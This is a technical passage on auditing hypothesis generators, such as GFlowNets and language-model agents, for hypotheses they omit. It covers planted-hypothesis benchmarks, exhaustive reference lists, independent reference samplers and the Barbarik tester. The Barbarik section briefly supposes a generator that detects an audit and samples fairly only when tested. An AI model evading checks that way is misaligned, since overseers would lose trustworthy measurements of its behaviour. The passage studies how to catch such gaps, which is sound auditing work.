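Part of the drop in recovery may be correct behavior, at least for noise. Noise lowers the planted hypothesis's posterior probability, so even a faithful generator would propose it less often. Without the posteriors, we can't tell how much of the drop is a fault. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so their recovery rates are weak evidence about current systems, although the pattern of difficulty may have changed less.

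In the college admission and shoe sales tasks, all four models achieved discovery rates above 50% at the easiest level even when they were shown no data. They could guess that good grades help applicants. The rates were below 20% for voting and personality, where the planted rules were less predictable. An auditor should therefore run each test once without data, because recovering a hypothesis the generator would have guessed anyway doesn't show whether it can find hypotheses in data.

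Liu and colleagues also inverted the admission rules so that, for instance, students with an F in math got in. Three of the four models still found simple inverted rules, but the average discovery rate fell below 15% on more complex versions. The omissions were selective and depended on the models' prior assumptions. A generator with the same weakness would likely miss a real hazard that works contrary to common expectations.

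### OpenHypBench

*Searching for What Matters* (October 2026), by researchers at Virginia Tech and Amazon, introduces a larger test called OpenHypBench, which contains 351 planted causal mechanisms in 15 data sets. Each data set has 53 to 65 variables and between one million and ten million rows. The researchers kept the variable names and the range of values from real data sets but replaced the causes with invented ones. A typical hypothesis might be that customers whose last purchase was more than 47 days ago are six percentage points more likely to leave. The system gets the table and an outcome, but isn't told how many mechanisms there are or which variables matter.

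The researchers treat two hypotheses as different mechanisms if they involve different variables, a different form of relationship or different conditions. To check a proposal, an evaluator intervenes on the hidden causal model and measures how the outcome changes. The proposal must get the effect size right to within 10%. Claude Opus 4.8 then decides whether it matches a plant. A correct proposal that matches no plant still counts toward precision, the share of proposals that are correct. This is sensible, since data with 20 or more mechanisms may well support hypotheses that nobody thought to list.

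HypAgent, an agent the researchers built for the task, did best, recovering 51% of the planted hypotheses. The next best system, a language model given a ranking of the most predictive variables, recovered 40%, and Claude Code recovered 39%. PC, a standard algorithm for finding causal graphs, recovered none, but it could still have found useful relationships. It produces arrows without the conditions and effect sizes that the matching rule requires.

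The matching rule matters just as much for HypAgent. It missed 172 planted hypotheses: 53 because it never found the relevant variable, 87 because it described the wrong form of relationship, and 32 because it got the size of the effect wrong. The table shows its recovery rate recalculated under looser rules, assuming that the 32 with the wrong effect size were otherwise correct.

| What counts as a recovery | Recovery rate |
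|---|---|
| Finding a relevant variable | 85% |
| Also describing the right form of relationship | 60% |
| Also getting the effect size within 10% | 51% |

Which figure to use depends on the purpose. For judging whether the generator directs attention to a hazard at all, 85% is the most relevant. If a guardrail has to compute a risk from the hypothesis, a wrong threshold or effect size can matter as much as a missing variable. The 53 misses call for a wider search, while the other 119 call for closer study of variables already found.

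Difficulty again depended on the kind of hypothesis. The stronger methods recovered 58% to 84% of planted hypotheses in which the cause was a combination of variables, such as a ratio. They did worse on effects limited to a subgroup and on Simpson's reversals, in which a relationship in the whole population reverses within each group. HypAgent's F1 score (an average of precision and recovery that is high only if both are) rose from 0.44 with 10,000 rows of data to 0.61 with ten million. It fell from 0.61 to 0.45 when the number of variables rose from 50 to 100.

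HypAgent looks for further mechanisms much as the boosted GFlowNets do. After accepting a hypothesis, it subtracts the variation that the hypothesis explains and searches the remainder. Without this step, its recovery rate fell by 12 percentage points and it produced 69% more duplicates.

One weakness of the test is that Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the candidate mechanisms, while all the systems based on language models used Claude Sonnet 4.6. If models from the same family tend to overlook the same ideas, the benchmark may contain few of the hypotheses that these systems are most likely to miss. An auditor could reduce this problem by drawing the planted hypotheses at random from the theory language or having people write them. Another benchmark from the same month, *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026), uses no synthetic data, on the grounds that such data simplify real observations.

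Still, HypAgent's stopping rule is good evidence for planting. It stops when none of its six latest ideas accounts for at least 2% of the remaining variation. Every reported run ended this way, after 20 to 36 of the 50 attempts allowed. To someone who didn't know which mechanisms had been planted, there would have seemed to be nothing left to find, but the search had failed to recover 49% of them and had not found a relevant variable for 15%.

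## The case for comparing against a complete list

HypAgent's misses could be counted only among the hypotheses that had been planted. Real data has no planted hypotheses, so an auditor can't count misses this way. But if the theory language is small enough, the auditor can list every hypothesis in it and compute each one's exact posterior probability. Comparing the generator's proposals with this list gives the omitted posterior mass directly. The auditor doesn't have to assume that planted hypotheses resemble natural ones, because the list contains both. The comparison also shows which hypotheses are missing, so the auditor can see whether the omissions are selective.

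### Building the list

Building an exact reference takes four steps: list every hypothesis, remove duplicates, compute each unnormalized score, and divide each score by the total. Causal graphs make a good example because we know exactly how many there are. Three variables form three pairs, and each pair can have no arrow or an arrow in either direction. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 diagrams. Two of these are loops (A → B → C → A and its reverse), which leaves 25.

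For *n* variables, the number of graphs without loops is

*a*(*n*) = Σ (−1)^(*k*+1) × C(*n*, *k*) × 2^(*k*(*n*−*k*)) × *a*(*n* − *k*)

where *k* runs from 1 to *n*, *a*(0) = 1, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* variables out of *n*. The formula picks *k* variables that have no incoming arrows. Each of them may or may not point to each of the other *n* − *k* variables, and the alternating signs correct for counting the same graph more than once. For three variables the terms are 36 − 12 + 1 = 25. The formula is also a useful check on the program that makes the list, since a program that finds 29,280 graphs on five variables has lost one.

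| Variables | Graphs without loops | Time to score them all at a million per second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 | under a millisecond |
| 4 | 543 | under a millisecond |
| 5 | 29,281 | 0.03 seconds |
| 6 | 3,781,503 | 4 seconds |
| 10 | about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | about 130,000 years |

The program can produce duplicates if it builds graphs by adding one arrow at a time. It reaches a graph with four arrows 24 times, once for each order in which the arrows can be added. Unless the auditor keeps only one copy, that graph will get 24 times the posterior weight it should have relative to a graph with one arrow.

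Scoring every graph takes less computation than the number of graphs suggests. *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, Góis and colleagues, 2022) used scores whose logarithm is a sum of one term per variable, where each term depends only on that variable and its direct causes. With five variables, each variable has 16 possible sets of direct causes, so the computer needs only 5 × 16 = 80 terms. The log score of any of the 29,281 graphs is then the sum of five of those terms. The paper puts the practical limit for a complete list at five variables, but six also seems manageable on an ordinary computer.

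### Distance and coverage

Let *pᵢ* be the exact posterior probability of hypothesis *i*, and *qᵢ* the probability that the generator proposes it on one draw. The L1 distance, Σ|*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*|, is a common way to compare the two distributions. It is 0 if they are identical and 2 if no hypothesis has positive probability under both. Half of it is the total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move between hypotheses to make the distributions equal.

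Coverage measures describe what the generator found. The posterior mass covered is the total posterior probability of the hypotheses it proposes within its budget, or 100% minus the omitted mass. Over many runs of *N* draws, this averages Σ*pᵢ*(1 − (1 − *qᵢ*)^*N*), where *pᵢ* is the posterior probability of hypothesis *i* and *qᵢ* is the chance that the generator proposes it on a given draw. The share of modes found is the fraction of separate regions of high-scoring hypotheses that the generator reaches, with small and large regions counted equally.

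These measures differ in the guardrail example, where hypotheses A to D have posteriors of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, and only D predicts serious harm. Suppose each hypothesis is its own mode and the generator has enough draws to propose every hypothesis it can.

| Generator | Total variation | Mass covered | Modes found | Risk estimate from raw proposals | Risk estimate after scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
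| Faithful | 0 | 100% | 4 of 4 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Omits D | 0.05 | 95% | 3 of 4 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Omits A | 0.60 | 40% | 3 of 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Proposes all four equally often | 0.35 | 100% | 4 of 4 | 24% | 5.8% |

The generator that omits D is nearly perfect by total variation, and the one that proposes everything equally often is poor. But an honest scorer fully corrects the second generator, because its list is complete and only the proportions are wrong. So coverage matters more than total variation distance if a scorer reweights the proposals. If the system averages the proposals directly, as it would with an amortized sampler, the proportions must be right too.

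Correlation is a weaker test than either. *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (Shen, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) points out that several studies had used a rank correlation between scores and sampling probabilities, which can be perfect even when the distribution is wrong. For example, a generator that proposes A to D in proportion to the squares of their posteriors puts them in the right order, so the correlation is 1. But it proposes D 0.57% of the time instead of 5%, and a sample of 100 draws would miss D 56% of the time.

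### A lower distance with fewer modes

Distance and coverage also disagreed in an experiment from September 2026. A drug molecule may have to suit several shapes of the same protein, and *Risk-Sensitive Reward Composition for Conditional GFlowNets* (Ribeiro dos Santos and Pöhner, 2026) studies how to combine the separate scores into one. The researchers tested GFlowNets on synthetic scores for all 65,536 eight-letter strings from a four-letter alphabet. Each string can be built in only one way, so they could calculate the sampler's probability for every string instead of estimating it from samples.

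In the hardest version, the 92% of strings that fell below a floor each got a score of 0.0001. The five training methods used the same network and differed only in where half of each training batch came from.

| Source of half the training batch | Modes found |
|---|---|
| Random strings | 99.8% |
| A "teacher" that supplies strings the sampler would not visit | 98.7% |
| Replay of high-scoring strings already visited | 38.5% |
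| Replay from two contrasting stores of visited strings | 35.2% |
| The sampler's own new strings (on-policy) | 17.4% |

Replaying high-scoring strings gave the best L1 distance of the five, 0.29, although it found only 39% of the modes. Training on random strings found nearly all the modes, but its L1 distance was 0.51.

This is possible because L1 weights each error by probability, while a count of modes does not. If a generator never produces hypotheses with a total posterior of *m*, it must give that probability to other hypotheses, so the L1 distance is at least 2*m*. A distance of 0.29 therefore limits *m* to about 15%. Replay missed 61% of the modes. If those modes had essentially no chance of appearing, they held at most about 15% of the posterior probability, so most of them must have been small, as D was.

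Random strings have the opposite weakness. Because 92% of them fall below the floor, they help the sampler find good regions, but it probably learns little from them about the right proportions within those regions. For a theory generator with an honest scorer, the sampler with the worse distance would still be the better choice.

On-policy training did worst because the sampler can get stuck on strings below the floor. These strings all have the same score, so a sampler that produces just one of them and sets *Z* equal to that score has zero loss on its own samples. In one run, the L1 distance was 2.000, which means the sampler put essentially no probability where it belonged. Replay can't fix this because it only repeats strings the sampler has already visited. With replay from two stores, up to 93% of samples were one letter away from a string below the floor, but the sampler didn't cross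 into the good region.

The disagreement extended beyond the floor to the three other scoring patterns the researchers tested. In the runs they display, either on-policy training or replay had the lowest distance each time. Yet these methods found on average only 53% to 81% of the modes, while random strings and the teacher found at least 99.8%. The disagreement appeared only when good strings were rare. When they were common, all five methods found essentially every mode.

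Wang, Lu and Wang (2026), in *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training*, describe a similar problem in language models trained as GFlowNets. They attribute part of it to replaying stored examples, which repeatedly reinforces a tiny part of the search space, so the outputs start to share nearly identical openings. To counter this, they choose the stored examples for diversity and a range of lengths as well as for high scores.

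A complete list can also help explain why a sampler falls short. Ribeiro dos Santos and Pöhner trained a copy of their network directly on the exact probabilities, this time on a grid of 1,024 cells. If the copy does well, the ordinary training is at fault, but if it also does badly, the network probably can't represent the distribution well. They measured errors relative to the L1 distance that a perfect sampler would show by chance at their sample size. For a pattern with scattered forbidden cells, the error was 1.7 times this benchmark with ordinary training and only 0.44 times for the copy, so the problem was the training rather than the network. For the pattern with a floor, the figures were 2.7 and 1.18, so part of the error came from the network.

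### Trained samplers against exact posteriors

Researchers have compared GFlowNets with complete lists from the start. Bengio, Jain and colleagues (2021) introduced the method in *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* and tested it on a four-dimensional grid with eight positions along each side, or 4,096 cells, and 16 modes near its corners. The GFlowNet found all 16 modes faster than a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm and a Markov chain Monte Carlo sampler, which explores by making small random changes to its current position.

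That was good evidence that the method could work, but the measures were lenient. A mode counted as found after a single visit, even if the sampler would rarely return to it. The error measure was the average of |*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*| over the cells, so on this grid two distributions that did not overlap at all would score only about 0.0005. A sampler that missed a mode holding 5% of the probability, but sampled everything else in the correct relative proportions, would score about 0.00002. Before deciding that a small number is good, an auditor should check whether the paper adds up the errors or averages them.

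Shen and colleagues later found that GFlowNets consistently drew low-scoring candidates too often. They built benchmarks from biological data in which they could list every candidate, and compared the scores of the sampled candidates with the scores a correct sampler would produce. The GFlowNets' average score approached the correct value very slowly or never reached it, even after tens of thousands of training rounds. Drawing too many weak candidates leaves fewer draws for the strong ones, so some strong candidates may never appear when the sampling budget is limited.

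Deleu and colleagues made the comparison for causal graphs. They generated 100 data points from each of 20 random graphs on five variables. For each dataset, they computed the exact posterior over all 29,281 graphs and trained a GFlowNet on the same scores. They then compared the exact and GFlowNet probabilities that one variable has an arrow to another, that a directed path connects them, and that one belongs to the other's Markov blanket (the set of variables that, once known, makes all the rest uninformative about it). The GFlowNet's probabilities correlated strongly with the exact ones.

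The researchers concluded that the GFlowNet approximates the posterior over graphs very accurately, but these comparisons can't rule out large omissions. Suppose the data leave open whether A causes B and whether C causes D, and each of the four combinations has a posterior probability of 25%. A generator that proposes only graphs with both arrows or neither, half the time each, gives each arrow the correct probability of 50%. Its path and Markov-blanket probabilities are also correct. Yet it omits every graph with exactly one of the two arrows, which is half the posterior mass. Since the researchers had all 29,281 exact probabilities, they could have measured directly how much posterior mass the GFlowNet omitted.

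They also used an exact result for a larger problem, with 11 proteins, where listing every graph is impractical. An algorithm from 2007 can compute the exact probability of each arrow without listing the graphs. Deleu and colleagues measured how well each method's arrow probabilities separated the arrows in a reference graph from the others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The GFlowNet scored 0.700, better than a conventional Markov chain Monte Carlo sampler (0.665) but well below the exact posterior (0.816). Like the five-variable comparison, this one does not show which whole graphs were missing.

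A larger complete list appears in *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* (Nam, Campbell and colleagues, 2025). The paper examines which parts of a small neural network matter for each of 36 tasks. Each hypothesis is a mask that switches each of 24 units on or off, so there are 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, hypotheses. The researchers scored each mask by the odds that the network still answers correctly without the units it switches off. Computing the exact posteriors for all the tasks took nearly 100 hours on a graphics processor, while a GFlowNet needed about 1% of that computation.

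The researchers drew 100,000 masks from the GFlowNet and 100,000 from the exact posterior. They drew another 100,000 from the exact posterior to see how much two exact samples would differ by chance. On a graph, the GFlowNet looks almost identical to the exact posterior, but its average result usually fell outside the 95% confidence interval for exact samples.

| Measure | Tasks where the GFlowNet fell within the exact interval |
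|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 10 of 36 (27.8%) |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 6 of 36 (16.7%) |
| Wasserstein distance | 3 of 36 (8.3%) |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the probabilities of individual masks, and the Wasserstein distance also accounts for how many units must change to turn one mask into another. A perfect sampler's scores would have fallen within the interval for nearly every task. Nam and colleagues describe the discrepancies as small but statistically significant, which seems right, since large samples can reveal differences too small to matter in practice.

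The experiment says less about omission. Even if every draw were different, 100,000 draws could include only 0.6% of the masks, and the posterior is fairly flat: a mask with 95% accuracy is only about 20 times as probable as one with 50%. So most masks would be absent from a perfect sample too. To find out which masks the GFlowNet neglects, the auditor would have to compute its probability of producing each one, as Ribeiro dos Santos and Pöhner did for their strings. That is harder here because the GFlowNet can switch off the same units in many orders, and the calculation has to include all of them. (HypoSpace, a benchmark for language models, also compares proposals with complete lists.)

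### Searching every short formula

Scientists often look for a formula that fits their data, a task known as symbolic regression. The usual search method is genetic programming, which keeps a population of formulas and repeatedly recombines and mutates the better ones. *Symbolic Regression by Exhaustive Search* (2021) pointed out that this method is not guaranteed to explore the whole space of formulas with reasonable computing power, and proposed listing the formulas instead.

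Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2022) developed a widely used version of this in *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression*. Their algorithm generates every formula up to a length limit, merges equivalent ones, and fits the adjustable numbers in each to the data. It ranks the formulas by description length, the amount of information needed to state a formula and then the data using that formula. *The functional form of galaxy and halo luminosity and mass functions* (2026) explains that description length approximates the negative logarithm of the Bayesian evidence, which is the likelihood averaged over the possible values of a formula's adjustable numbers. Description lengths can therefore be converted into approximate posteriors. With equal priors, a formula whose description is 3 nats shorter (a nat is about 1.44 bits) is about 20 times as probable.

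Merging is harder for formulas than for graphs. When *p*₁ and *p*₂ are free to vary, *p*₁(*x* + *p*₂) and *p*₁*x* + *p*₂ can both describe any straight line that isn't flat. Equivalent formulas fit equally well but may have different description lengths. *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (2025) therefore still considers the different ways of writing each function in its ranking.

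In *The Inefficiency of Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression* (2024), Kronberger, Olivetti de Franca and colleagues used such a list to audit genetic programming. They considered formulas with one input variable and a small set of operations, and measured length as the number of symbols. There were 80,407 distinct formulas of length 10 or less and 1,083,803 of length 12 or less. They fitted all of them to two real data sets, one on the flow of water through rough pipes and one on accelerations within galaxies. Then they ran genetic programming 50 times for each data set and length limit, with up to 25,000 evaluations per run.

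It never found the best formula in these settings. The main reason seems to be repetition. On the pipe data, about half the formulas in each generation simplified to a constant, and only 10% to 20% of the formulas it evaluated over a whole run were distinct, compared with about 10% on the galaxy data. The table shows how much of the list one run reached, estimated from these figures.

| Search | Share of formulas up to length 10 | Share of formulas up to length 12 |
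|---|---|---|
| Complete list | 100% | 100% |
| Genetic programming, pipe data | 3–6% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Genetic programming, galaxy data | about 3% | about 0.2% |
| 25,000 random picks from the list, without repeats | 31% | 2.3% |

The last row compares these failures with random search. At length 10, a random search with the same number of evaluations would find the best formula in about 31% of runs, so zero successes in 50 runs is strong evidence of a gap. At length 12, random search would succeed in only 2.3% of runs, so it would also have about a 31% chance of failing all 50. Looser targets, such as reaching a given level of error, provide better evidence at length 12. To meet them, genetic programming had to examine roughly ten times as many formulas as random search did.

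The comparison is somewhat unfair to genetic programming, as Kronberger and colleagues acknowledge. The random search picks from a list with duplicates already removed, and the comparison leaves out the computation needed for fitting. Genetic programming fits each formula quickly and roughly, and it used much less computation overall. Fitting the whole list to the galaxy data took about five days on 320 processor cores. Genetic programming also looks for one good formula, so skipping most of the list is not a fault in itself.

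Missing the best formula can still matter. At length 12, the best formula in the list had a log-likelihood of 1,013.24 on the galaxy data, and the best that genetic programming found in any run had 1,001.65. The difference is 11.59, so the data are about 100,000 times as probable under the missing formula as under the one the search found. This ratio compares best fits, and penalizing additional adjustable numbers would change it. But if the two formulas had similar priors and penalties, a posterior computed from the search results would leave out the formula that should get nearly all the weight. At length 10, the difference was only 1.68, a factor of about five.

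Kronberger and colleagues repeated the pipe experiment with Operon, a more advanced program, in case their simple implementation was at fault. Operon came closer but didn't find the best formula either. Its error was 6% above the optimum at length 10 and 15% above at length 12.

The list has flaws. The simplification step stops after a fixed number of rounds, so some duplicates survive, and several of the top-ranked formulas are copies of one another with the signs changed. If two equally good formulas should each have a 50% share but one is listed twice, its share will appear to be 67%. The fitting step can also stop at poor values for a formula's constants and give a good formula a bad score. If a generator disagrees with the list, an auditor should therefore check the list too.

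Researchers have since used exhaustive search to find new formulas as well as to audit other searches. *The functional form of galaxy and halo luminosity and mass functions* applies it to formulas that describe how many galaxies there are of each brightness or mass. The reason for using it there is that astronomers' existing formulas are quite simple, so a better one may well be short enough to appear on a complete list.

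A complete list of short formulas can miss longer ones that fit better. When Kronberger and colleagues let genetic programming use up to 20 symbols, it found a formula for the pipe data with an error 11% lower than that of the best of the 1,083,803 formulas on the list. Raising the list's limit from 10 symbols to 12 had made it about 13 times longer. At that rate of growth, a list that went up to 20 symbols would contain about 36 billion formulas, and fitting them all on the same computers would take roughly 450 years. An auditor with only the short list has to hope that a generator's coverage of short formulas carries over to long ones.

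## The case for checking with an independent sampler

An auditor can't list every hypothesis in a large theory language, but can search it with a second algorithm, called a reference sampler. The sampler uses the same unnormalized scores as the generator but has no learned parts, so training can't introduce gaps in its search. If it finds a high-scoring hypothesis that the generator almost never proposes, the auditor has found an omission. This also works on real data, where the correct hypothesis isn't known in advance.

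### How reference samplers search

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) changes one hypothesis a little at a time. A common version, the Metropolis rule, has four steps:

1. Start from any hypothesis, such as a causal graph with no arrows.
2. Choose a small change at random, such as adding, removing or reversing an arrow.
3. If the changed hypothesis has a higher score, move to it. If it has a lower score, move with a probability equal to the new score divided by the old one.
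4. Record the current hypothesis and repeat.

If the sampler is as likely to propose each change as its reverse, a long enough run visits every hypothesis in proportion to its score. The acceptance rule uses only ratios of scores, so it doesn't need their sum. But the run required can be very long. If every route between two good hypotheses passes through one that scores a millionth as much, the chain accepts that step about once in a million attempts and gets trapped on one side, as Fard (2025) explains.

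Parallel tempering reduces this problem by running several chains at once, each on the scores raised to a different power between 0 and 1. At a power of 1/4, a drop to a millionth becomes a drop to about 1/32, which a chain can cross easily. The algorithm occasionally proposes swapping the current hypotheses of two chains, and a rule similar to step 3 determines whether the swap happens. A hypothesis found by a chain with a lower power can then reach the chain that uses the original scores.

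*Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo* (Grosse, Ancha and Roy, 2016) studies annealed importance sampling, which brings in the data gradually. The algorithm draws a hypothesis from the prior and scores it as prior × likelihood^β, where β rises from 0 to 1 in stages. At each stage, it multiplies a running weight by the ratio of the hypothesis's new score to its old one, then makes an MCMC move. Averaged over many runs, the final weight equals *Z*, the sum of all hypotheses' scores at β = 1. Sequential Monte Carlo takes a population of hypotheses through similar stages and periodically replaces those with low weights with copies of those with high weights.

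### Why one find is enough

When the reference sampler finds a high-scoring hypothesis, the auditor can compute its score directly and check how often the generator proposes it. This check is valid even if the sampler stopped too early or has a bug, or if the hypothesis came from an engineer's guess. But if the sampler finds nothing new, that proves little about the generator's coverage, because both algorithms may have missed the same hypotheses.

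A high score is not yet a high posterior, because the posterior also depends on *Z*. The auditor can get around this by comparing the find with something the generator does propose. If *S* is the score and *q* the probability of a proposal, a faithful generator has *q*(A) = *S*(A)/*Z* and *q*(B) = *S*(B)/*Z*. Dividing one by the other cancels *Z*:

*q*(A) / *q*(B) = *S*(A) / *S*(B)

Suppose hypotheses A and B both score 0.0004, but the generator proposes A with probability 2% and B with probability 0.002%. It should propose them equally often, yet it proposes A 1,000 times as often as B. A appears in 87% of 100-draw runs and B in 0.2%. If only B predicts harm, nearly every run will omit that prediction.

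The mismatch shows that at least one of the two rates is wrong, but not which one. The generator may be proposing A far too often, and B's 0.002% may be correct. This hardly matters if the system has an honest scorer, because the scorer weights hypotheses by their scores. B should get the same weight as A, so any answer that relies on A is missing an equal contribution from B.

The check needs a value for *q*(B), which the auditor can't estimate by counting proposals if the generator never proposes B. If the generator can build B in only one way, the auditor multiplies the probabilities of the steps. If it can build B in many ways, the auditor can estimate *q*(B) with the method da Silva, Alves and colleagues (2025) use in *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?* They use the backward policy from trajectory balance to sample paths that take the hypothesis apart. For each path, they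 divide the generator's probability of building the hypothesis that way by the backward policy's probability of choosing the path, and they average the results.

For example, a generator might build a two-arrow graph by adding the arrows in one order with probability 0.00001 and in the other with probability 0.00003. If the backward policy picks each order half the time, dividing each probability by 0.5 gives ratios of 0.00002 and 0.00006. Their average is 0.00004, which is the correct total probability of generating the graph.

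Ten arrows can be ordered in 3.6 million ways, and a small sample can easily miss the few orders that the generator is most likely to produce. The estimate is then too low, which can make a hypothesis look omitted when it isn't. Counting how often the hypothesis appears in draws from the generator guards against this error. If B had a 2% chance per draw, it would be absent from all 1,000 draws in only about two of every billion such runs.

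Ratios also reveal errors across a whole distribution. If we plot the logarithm of *q* against the logarithm of the score, a generator that samples in proportion to the score gives a line with a slope of 1. Shen and colleagues cite a slope of 0.58 for a GFlowNet trained to generate small molecules. At that slope, a molecule with 1,000 times the score of another appears only about 55 times as often, so the generator samples weak candidates too often and strong ones too rarely.

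### From pairs to subsets

da Silva and colleagues extend the comparison to larger groups in a measure they call flow consistency in subgraphs. The auditor picks a subset of hypotheses and rescales both the scores and the generator's probabilities so that each adds up to 1 within the subset. The total variation distance between the two then measures the error, and the auditor averages it over many subsets. *Z* cancels here too.

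In the example with hypotheses A to D, C and D have posteriors of 10% and 5%, so their shares within the pair should be 67% and 33%. A generator that omits D gives C 100%, an error of 0.33. Averaged over all six pairs, the error is 0.096, about twice the generator's overall total variation distance of 0.05. But if the auditor forms pairs only from the generator's proposals, D never appears and the error is zero.

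How well the measure works therefore depends on where its subsets come from. Da Silva and colleagues prove that it is zero exactly when the generator is correct, provided every subset of the chosen size has some chance of being selected. In practice, they use a fixed sampling policy to produce batches and take subsets from those. An auditor looking for omissions could fill half of each subset with hypotheses from the reference, so that the comparison would include hypotheses like D.

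On two tasks small enough for an exact calculation, generating sets and generating sequences, the measure had rank correlations of 0.99 and 0.90 with the true total variation distance and took up to a thousand times less computation. This is good evidence that the measure can rank generators. The formal guarantee is much weaker. It bounds the true distance by the measured average plus two error terms. One of these terms is the largest error in probability on any subset, multiplied by the number of hypotheses and divided by twice the subset size. For the 29,281 causal graphs on five variables and subsets of 128, a largest error of 1% makes this term 1.14, which is more than the maximum possible total variation distance of 1.

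The same experiments show that easier measures can mislead. Two GFlowNet variants, trained without a constraint that ties the learned flow to the score, found more high-scoring objects than the standard version. They also got 100% on an accuracy measure based on average scores, while the standard version got 94% on sets and 81% on multisets. But the subset measure showed that only the standard version sampled in the right proportions. With a trustworthy scorer to correct the proportions, the variants might still be the better choice.

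### Checking the reference from both ends

A fruitless search is more reassuring the better the reference sampler explores. A common test of exploration is to start several chains in different places and compare the variation between them with the variation within each, using the Gelman–Rubin statistic. In *Particle GFlowNets*, da Silva, Mesquita and Lahlou (2026) restart their training chains when this statistic exceeds a threshold. But Grosse and colleagues point out that the chains may all start near the same mode, in which case they will agree with one another while missing the other modes.

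Grosse and colleagues use bidirectional Monte Carlo. Annealed importance sampling estimates *Z* correctly on average, but a few rare runs can contribute most of that average, so a typical run gives an estimate that is too low. The chance that an estimate is too high by a factor of *k* or more is at most 1/*k*. Running the same process in reverse, from an exact posterior draw back to the prior, estimates 1/*Z* in the same way, so it tends to underestimate 1/*Z* and overestimate *Z*. The true value of *Z* therefore usually lies between the two estimates.

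The average gap between the logarithms of the two estimates is at least as large as the Jeffreys divergence between the reference's samples and the posterior, which grows both when a sampler undersamples good hypotheses and when it oversamples bad ones. Suppose one region holds 5% of the posterior and the reference ends there with probability 0.005%. The Jeffreys divergence is then at least 0.35 nats, so an average gap below 0.35 nats rules out that the reference reaches any region holding 5% of the posterior a thousand times too rarely.

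The reverse run needs an exact posterior draw, which auditors usually can't get for real data. For simulated data, they can use the planted hypothesis if it was drawn from the prior. The upper estimate of *Z* also helps auditors judge a hypothesis they find. If the hypothesis scores 0.0004 and the upper estimate is 0.02, its posterior is probably at least 2%.

Grosse and colleagues tested how tight the bound is on 7 × 7 grids, where they could calculate everything. One grid had four regions separated by a barrier, with 87% of the probability in a single region. Even with 1,000 stages, the reference divided its samples badly between the regions. The true divergence was 1.085 and the bound was 1.184. On an easier grid, the bound was 0.0705, more than ten times the true value of 0.0052, but both figures were low enough to show that the sampler was working. The bound can overstate a reference's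 divergence but, apart from chance variation between runs, cannot understate it.

Applying the result to real data means assuming that the real and simulated cases are equally hard, and Grosse and colleagues know of no rigorous test for this. They suggest estimating the model's general settings from the real data, simulating new data with those settings, and checking that forward runs improve at a similar rate on both. This check could miss a hypothesis that explains the real data but is improbable under the simulation's settings.

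### Barbarik

The ratio check above needs the generator's probabilities, which an outside auditor may not have. *On Testing of Uniform Samplers* (Chakraborty and Meel, 2019) introduced Barbarik, a tester that needs only the sampler's outputs. They designed it for samplers that should pick each solution to a set of logical constraints with equal probability. Some of their problems had about 2⁹⁰ solutions. A test that only examines samples would need a sample size that grows with the square root of the number of solutions, which is roughly 35 trillion for these problems.

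Barbarik avoids this cost by reducing the problem to two solutions:

1. Draw one solution from the sampler under test and one from a reference sampler that is known to be uniform.
2. Write new constraints that only these two solutions satisfy.
3. Run the sampler on the new constraints many times and count how often each solution appears.
4. Reject the sampler if the counts are too unequal. Otherwise repeat with other pairs, and accept it if they all pass.

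With the settings used in the experiments, Barbarik accepts a sampler with at least 90% probability if the sampler gives every solution a probability within 60% of the correct one, and rejects it with at least 90% probability if its L1 distance from uniform is at least 0.9. There is no guarantee for samplers that meet neither condition.

These settings are loose for an audit of omissions. If a sampler draws with equal probability from the solutions it finds, its L1 distance from uniform reaches 0.9 only when it omits 45% of all solutions, so Barbarik's guarantee of rejection starts there. In practice, Barbarik may well catch smaller gaps. If 5% of solutions are missing, the reference sampler will draw at least one of them in 99.4% of tests with 100 pairs.

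On all 101 problems, Barbarik accepted UniGen2, a sampler with theoretical guarantees, and rejected two samplers without them. Each acceptance took 1,729,750 samples, while 250 were enough for a rejection. Earlier statistical tests had used tens of thousands of samples per sampler without reliably distinguishing the three.

*Testing Uniform Random Samplers* (2025) warns that the results are unreliable if the reference sampler is not uniform, because the reference may never supply the solutions that the tested sampler omits. The test could then accept a faulty sampler. A rejection seems more reliable, since a uniform sampler should return any two solutions equally often, however the auditor chose them.

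To reject bad samplers, the test also requires the sampler to treat the two solutions the same way under the new constraints as under the old ones. Meel, Pote and Chakraborty (2020), in *On Testing of Samplers*, call this subquery consistency and say that nobody knows how to test for it. A generator that detects the audit could violate it by sampling fairly whenever a problem has only two solutions. Chakraborty and Meel randomize how they build the new constraints to make them harder to recognize. This helps against deliberate evasion, but it may help less against a network that happens to behave differently on small problems.

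Posteriors are rarely uniform, so auditing a theory generator needs a version of the test for unequal scores. Meel and colleagues provide one, Barbarik2, but the number of samples it needs grows with the square of the largest ratio between two scores. If each bit halves the prior, a ten-bit difference in length between two hypotheses that fit equally well multiplies that number by about a million. *On Scalable Testing of Samplers* (2023) tests a successor, Barbarik3, with a reference sampler that converts the constraints into a form allowing exact sampling and exact probabilities. An auditor who could do that for a theory language would have nearly everything a complete list of hypotheses provides.

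### Estimating what both samplers missed

The overlap between two samplers gives a rough estimate of how many hypotheses neither has found. This is the calculation behind error seeding, with the reference's finds taking the place of the seeded errors. If the generator finds *n*₁ hypotheses above some score, the reference finds *n*₂, and *m* are on both lists, the total is about

*n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

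For example, suppose the generator finds 50 hypotheses, the reference sampler finds 60, and 40 appear in both. The estimated total is 50 × 60 / 40 = 75. Together they have found 70, so about 5 remain, and the generator has found about two-thirds of the total.

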